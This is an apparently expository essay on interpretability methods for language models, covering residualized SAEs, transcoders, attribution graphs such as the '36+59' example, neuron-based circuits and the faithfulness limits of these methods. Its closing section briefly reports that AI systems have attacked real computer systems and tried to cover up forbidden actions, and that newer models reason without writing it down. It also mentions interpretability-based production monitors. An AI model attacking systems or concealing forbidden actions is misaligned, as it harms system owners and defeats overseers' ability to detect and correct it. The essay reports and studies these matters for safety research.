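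On Gemma 2 9B, with 160 active latents and between four and seven layers replaced in order, residualized SAEs raised cross-entropy by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. That is a large improvement, but the damage is still severe. An increase of 0.74 roughly halves the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token, and an increase of 2.37 cuts it by about 90%.

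Poduval and colleagues also checked whether the damage from replacing a set of layers $S$ equals the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. If $\Delta_S$ is the increase in cross-entropy, their measure is

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}.$$

Replacing all four layers with ordinary SAEs on Pythia did much less damage than the separate results would predict. A plausible reason is that the SAEs omit some of the same information at each layer, so the losses overlap. For residualized SAEs with at least 80 active latents, the separate results predicted the damage from joint replacement much more closely.

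The evidence that residualized SAEs have more useful individual latents is mixed. On Pythia, with 40 active latents, probing with the best five latents for each concept was 88% accurate for residualized SAEs and 85% for ordinary SAEs, but the gap almost disappeared with 320 active latents. Residualized SAEs usually did better on a test of targeted ablation and worse on a test of removing false associations, but Chanin found both tests unreliable.

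### What counts as one concept?

These designs use different definitions of "the same feature." Lindsey and colleagues point out that in crosscoders, features at different layers count as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if their direction changes.

| Design | What makes it one concept at two layers | Its direction | Its strength on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | Nearly the same direction at both | Fixed | Can differ between layers |
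| Crosscoder | Activity on the same tokens at both | Can differ between layers | One value for all layers |
| Residualized SAE | The earlier vector predicts it at the later layer | Changed by the affine map | Encoded once, plus any unpredicted change |

Suppose a model detects French at layer 5, the direction for French rotates over the next few layers, and layer 12 adds information that favours French words. A multi-layer SAE would probably use different latents before and after the rotation. A crosscoder could use one latent throughout, and its directions for later layers would include the added information. Residualized SAEs trained on layers 5 and 15 would have a French latent at layer 5 but might have none at layer 15 if the affine map can predict all the changes in between.

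All of these descriptions could reconstruct the activations well even if the French representation at layer 5 does not cause the one at layer 15. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the model itself.

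## What changes when information flow is traced through features?

A map of information flow has nodes, which are parts of the model, and edges, which measure how much one part contributes to another. In the 2022 account of the indirect object task, the nodes are attention heads. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for the repeated name's position and one for its identity, and a single number per edge can't separate them.

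Suppose a later component reads the residual stream along a vector $w$, and a head's output $o$ is a sum of features with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$. The edge between them is

$$w \cdot o = \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

If one feature contributes 3 to an edge and another contributes −2, the edge's total is 1. Ranking edges by size would put this edge below one with a single contribution of 1.5, even though this edge carries more information. Averaging over prompts can hide even more. If a head contributes 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, its average edge is zero.

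Polysemantic neurons cause a related problem. Each neuron has the same output weights whichever concept activates it, so averaging edges over many texts can connect circuits that are never active together.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, found a case of cancellation in GPT-2 small. They traced the inputs to a latent in an early attention layer that is active inside square brackets, using text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". At the "3", a latent for opening brackets contributed 314% of the activation, so the other inputs together must have contributed about −214%. Most of the suppression came from a latent for closing brackets.

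Both latents acted mainly through the same attention head. An edge from that head would contain only what remained after their effects cancelled, so a researcher would miss that the head handles opening and closing brackets in opposite ways.

### How latents become nodes

To calculate how much one latent contributes to another, researchers need a linear path between them. The path through attention is linear if they hold the attention pattern fixed, but the path through an MLP isn't, because the MLP's nonlinear function mixes the effects of all its inputs.

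In 2024, Ge and colleagues got around this with transcoders, as did Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder has the same layout as an SAE but a different target. It reads the vector $h'$ that enters an MLP and predicts the MLP's output $m$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h' + b_i), \qquad \hat m = \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

The only nonlinearity is now inside each latent, so everything that happens between two latents is linear. If latent $i$ writes to the stream and a later latent $j$ reads it at the same token, the edge is

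$$f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i).$$

If a head carries the information from position $s$ to position $t$, the edge is

$$f_i\, A_{t,s}\; w_j^\top W_O W_V\, d_i.$$

The number $w_j \cdot d_i$ is the same on every text, so an edge found on one text should help predict what happens on others. A feature's effect through an ordinary MLP varies between texts because it depends on what else is in the MLP's input.

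Ge and colleagues then worked backwards from an output, dropping every latent whose contribution was below a threshold. They dropped latents during the backward pass so that no latent could get credit for an effect that passed through a dropped one. In a linear graph, the contributions of the remaining starting points add up to the activation that the graph explains, so they could evaluate a circuit without ablating anything, which avoids the problem of backup heads.

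Sparse feature circuits, which Marks and colleagues also introduced in 2024, use SAE latents as nodes but leave the model's own MLPs in place. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method scores each latent with integrated gradients, moving the latent's strength from its value on an altered copy of a sentence to its value on the original. This approximation needs several backward passes.

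### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A model often strengthens the same feature over several layers. With one transcoder per layer, every repetition becomes a separate node. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore let each latent write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, the prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

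$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell}\ \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{layer } k} f_i\, d_i^{\ell},$$

where $d_i^{\ell}$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes at layer $\ell$. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with latents in layer 1.

To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with these latents and add back each reconstruction error as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalization at their original values. On that one prompt, the resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original. Its attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active latents, the errors and the most likely next tokens. The edge from latent $i$ to latent $j$ is

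$$a_{i\to j} = f_i \sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} (d_i^{\ell})^\top J_\ell\; w_j.$$

Here $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the layers of latents $i$ and $j$, and $J_\ell$ combines all the linear routes from layer $\ell$ to latent $j$, both along the residual stream and through the attention heads.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, $N^2$ gives the influence of one node on another over two steps, $N^3$ over three, and the total is

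$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning then removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

### One graph: 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Their graph starts with latents on the two numbers. Some represent the exact number, some its last digit, and others its approximate size.

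Attention copies this information to the "=" token, where lookup-table latents combine the two numbers. One is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, while others combine the numbers' approximate sizes. The last-digit latents then activate latents for "the sum ends in 5", and the size latents activate latents for "the sum is about 92". Both help activate latents for sums ending in 95, which raise the probability of the right answer.

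The lookup step is necessary because a latent's strength before the threshold is a number that depends on the first addend plus a number that depends on the second. Suppose a latent were meant to detect "the sum is 5" directly and was active on 1+4 and 2+3. Its strengths before the threshold for 1+3 and 2+4 have the same total as those for 1+4 and 2+3, so it would also be active on 1+3, 2+4, or both.

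The researchers checked the graph by flipping the sign of groups of latents in the original model and recording what changed. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. Suppressing the approximate sizes weakened the size route without affecting the last-digit route.

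These results fit the graph well, but not in every detail. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The checks are also fairly coarse, because the researchers grouped the latents by hand, kept attention patterns fixed during the interventions, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

Latents for addition are unusually easy to check because researchers can test each one on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues had only example texts, they mislabeled several of these latents, such as mistaking the "6 plus 9" latent for a "sum ends in 5" latent. Labels for vaguer concepts are probably less reliable.

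### What the measurements show

The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million latents, an average of 235 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, a dictionary of 10 million latents had an error of 11.5% with 88 active. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the smaller model's MLPs without adding back the errors, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. This is a hard test because they chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, as they do when SAEs replace several layers in order.

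Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through latents instead of error nodes. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from latents or tokens. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. The table gives examples for two kinds of dictionary with 10 million latents each. The path length comes from a different prompt than the scores.

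| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the large difference in replacement scores may come mostly from path length. If about 80% of the influence at each step comes from latents or tokens, the traceable share after 2.3 steps is $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. The same calculation for the per-layer transcoders gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both estimates are close to the measured scores, although the match could be partly luck because the prompts differ. Shorter paths make a graph easier to follow, but they are an improvement only if the model takes so few steps.

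Interventions on the original model give some support for the graphs. When the researchers ablated one latent and measured the effect on another, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same small changes in the original model and in the version built for a single prompt. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew in later layers, especially in the size of the effects.

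### Two hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether a small circuit can be found without a dictionary. They used the subject-verb agreement test from the sparse feature circuits work, in which a model has to choose, for example, "are" over "is" after "The parents". They selected the most important nodes in Llama 3.1 8B and replaced every other node's activation with its average. A good circuit should preserve the logit difference between the two verbs, and ablating only the circuit should remove that difference.

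Earlier comparisons had shown a large advantage for SAE latents over neurons, but they treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. These are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, just after the nonlinearity. With the same scoring method, this made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller and closed most of the gap with SAEs.

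A better attribution method, RelP, closed the rest of the gap. It treats every nonlinear operation as linear on the given input by fixing attention patterns, normalization factors and part of the activation function. It also corrects for the gated MLPs in Llama, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. A gradient would count this product twice, so RelP halves the gradient. One backward pass then gives scores for all neurons. With RelP, about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly.

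Most of the apparent advantage of latents on this task came from comparing them with the wrong coordinates, and better attribution removed the rest. Finding a small circuit didn't require making the units less polysemantic. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help residual-stream SAEs, so the choice of attribution method seems to have mattered more for neurons than for SAEs.

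A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, though. When Arora and colleagues included edges, they needed about a tenth of the candidates, on the order of 100,000, to reach 80% of the behaviour, even though the task was simple subject-verb agreement in templated sentences.

They tried a harder case from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In Llama, 257 neurons had high scores, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the latents in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital".

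Steering five of the six groups changed the answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, produced capitals of other states. One "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. But the researchers chose a separate steering strength for each group, and some descriptions fit loosely, such as that of the "say Austin" group, which includes a neuron that responds to words ending in "un".

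Polysemanticity may matter less in a graph for a single prompt because usually only one of a unit's meanings applies there. Attribution graphs rely on this too. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a question about Michael Jordan's sport includes a latent that activates more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

Generalizing across prompts remains difficult even with latents. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest constant weights of a "say a game name" latent and found many connections to unrelated concepts. Two latents that are never active together can still have a large weight between them because so many directions share the residual stream. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together made the list much clearer, but this correction depends heavily on co-occurrence and tends to miss cases where one latent suppresses another.

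### Are neurons more readable than people thought?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, go further than Arora and colleagues. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* studies a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single main function, and another model, given a written description of a neuron, could predict with 95% accuracy whether it would be active in a text. That accuracy comes from an easy test, which uses random texts for comparison and also produces high scores for SAE latents.

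Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In an informal audit of Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main job. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Still, the result differs greatly from that of the 2023 one-layer model, whose median neuron scored 0. Arora and colleagues suspect that newer designs such as gated MLPs help, since these designs may allow more features without making the activations less sparse.

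If this holds up, researchers may not need dictionaries for MLPs. But the residual stream and the outputs of attention layers have no neurons, so the argument doesn't extend to them.

### Credit without training or gradients

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that keeps whole heads and MLPs as nodes. It uses the fact that both do a kind of lookup. A head uses attention weights to combine values from earlier tokens, and an MLP uses its activations to combine the output vectors of its neurons.

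UNPACK starts with each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit. It divides a head's contribution among the tokens whose values produced it, then among the earlier components that attracted attention to those tokens. It divides an MLP's contribution among its neurons, then among the components that activated them. It repeats these steps until all contributions are assigned to input tokens. The calculation needs one forward pass and no dictionary. Some versions also trace contributions through the query side of attention.

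In GPT-2 small, the correct name received the most credit in 97% of 100 indirect object sentences. Simple copying could explain this, so the repeated name is a better test. It kept strong credit at its first mention but lost it at its second, where the model detects the repetition. Sentences with three different names didn't show this pattern. Chen and colleagues also found the pattern in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, they recovered the three known connections between groups of heads, including whether each went through queries, keys or values.

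Better attribution can recover a known circuit from the original components, but UNPACK gives the strength and route of a connection without identifying the information it carries. It can also exaggerate contributions that nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3.1 and −3.0, their total is 0.1, so dividing credit in proportion would give them 31 and −30 times the total credit. Chen and colleagues limit this effect with a correction to the denominator. Splitting a head's output into features would show why the two contributions have opposite signs.

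### What a dictionary hides

Errors are the most visible distortion in a dictionary-based graph. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs, so tracing stops there. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers would most want explanations for unusual inputs like this. As with SAEs, larger dictionaries may not remove the errors.

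Holding attention patterns fixed also hides how those patterns are computed. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues' later QK attributions address some of these cases. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed, so switching from features to neurons doesn't solve the problem.

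Feature splitting also gives one concept several nodes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They found no latent that was active on all twelve, but several "say during" latents that were each active on some. They group such latents by hand, which takes a lot of work and makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

The graphs contain only active latents. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" latents that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answered a question, we may need to know why these latents were *inactive*, but a standard graph leaves them out.

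### The right output by a different mechanism

A more serious problem is that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs without computing them the same way. A July 2025 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread demonstrates this for a layer that computes absolute values, using training data that repeats one input.

Here is a simplified version with three numbers. Usually only one of them differs from zero, and it lies between −1 and 1, but the input (1, 1, 1) is very common. A faithful transcoder has six latents, one for the positive and one for the negative part of each number. It needs three active latents for (1, 1, 1). If only one latent may be active at a time, training can add a seventh:

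$$f_7 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1), \qquad d_7 = \left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac12\right).$$

This latent has strength 2 on (1, 1, 1), more than any other, and it outputs exactly (1, 1, 1). It is inactive on the rest of the data. The transcoder therefore makes no errors in training. But if we lower the first input number to 0.8, the layer outputs (0.8, 1, 1), while the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph would show each input number affecting all three outputs, although the layer handles them separately.

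The note also explains that this problem is limited because each transcoder has to match the model's real activations after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a different mechanism. It compares this to two sorting algorithms that must have the same memory contents after every step and so are probably the same algorithm.

Cross-layer transcoders weaken this defence because a latent can contribute directly to a later layer's output. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with binary inputs, that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. Suppose one layer detects "A and B" and the next combines the result with C. A single early latent, $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B + C - 2)$, gives the same answer and can write it at the later layer. The graph then has no edge from "A and B" to the answer,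 even though erasing "A and B" in the model would change the answer.

Something similar may happen in the Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthen each other, but the cross-layer graph lacks this interaction. If the interaction does occur in the model, the cross-layer graph's shorter path is wrong.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on a task that researchers already partly understood, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain neurons raise the probability of years after the start year and lower that of earlier ones, and that this boundary shifts with the start year.

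Some of the transcoder's latents looked like parts of this mechanism, but others did not. One of the most influential raised the probability of years above about 60, whatever the start year. Another had an effect only when the start year was 11. A third favoured small numbers. Together, such latents could produce the right predictions by covering many special cases rather than applying a general rule.

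This evidence is suggestive at most. Goodfire selected the latents from a single prompt, and more prompts might have produced a cleaner set. Its researchers also measured each latent's effect on the output in isolation, ignoring interactions between latents. They think the results broadly support the method, because it found relevant latents without the carefully designed experiments of the 2023 study.

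Ameisen and colleagues mainly reply that a graph is a hypothesis, which researchers must then test on the original model. They also point out that the rest of their method works with per-layer transcoders or neurons, and they suggest training dictionaries directly for faithfulness. Testing protects against a wrong edge that someone thinks to check, but it helps less with a step the graph leaves out, since nobody would know to look for it.

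### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year. The team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

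One reason is that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely. But most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern the models' behaviour. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to these actions.

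A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to safety.

Neither change means that attribution graphs don't work, but monitoring requires quick, reliable answers to specific questions, and a graph of a single prompt can take a researcher hours to interpret. Lindsey reports more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
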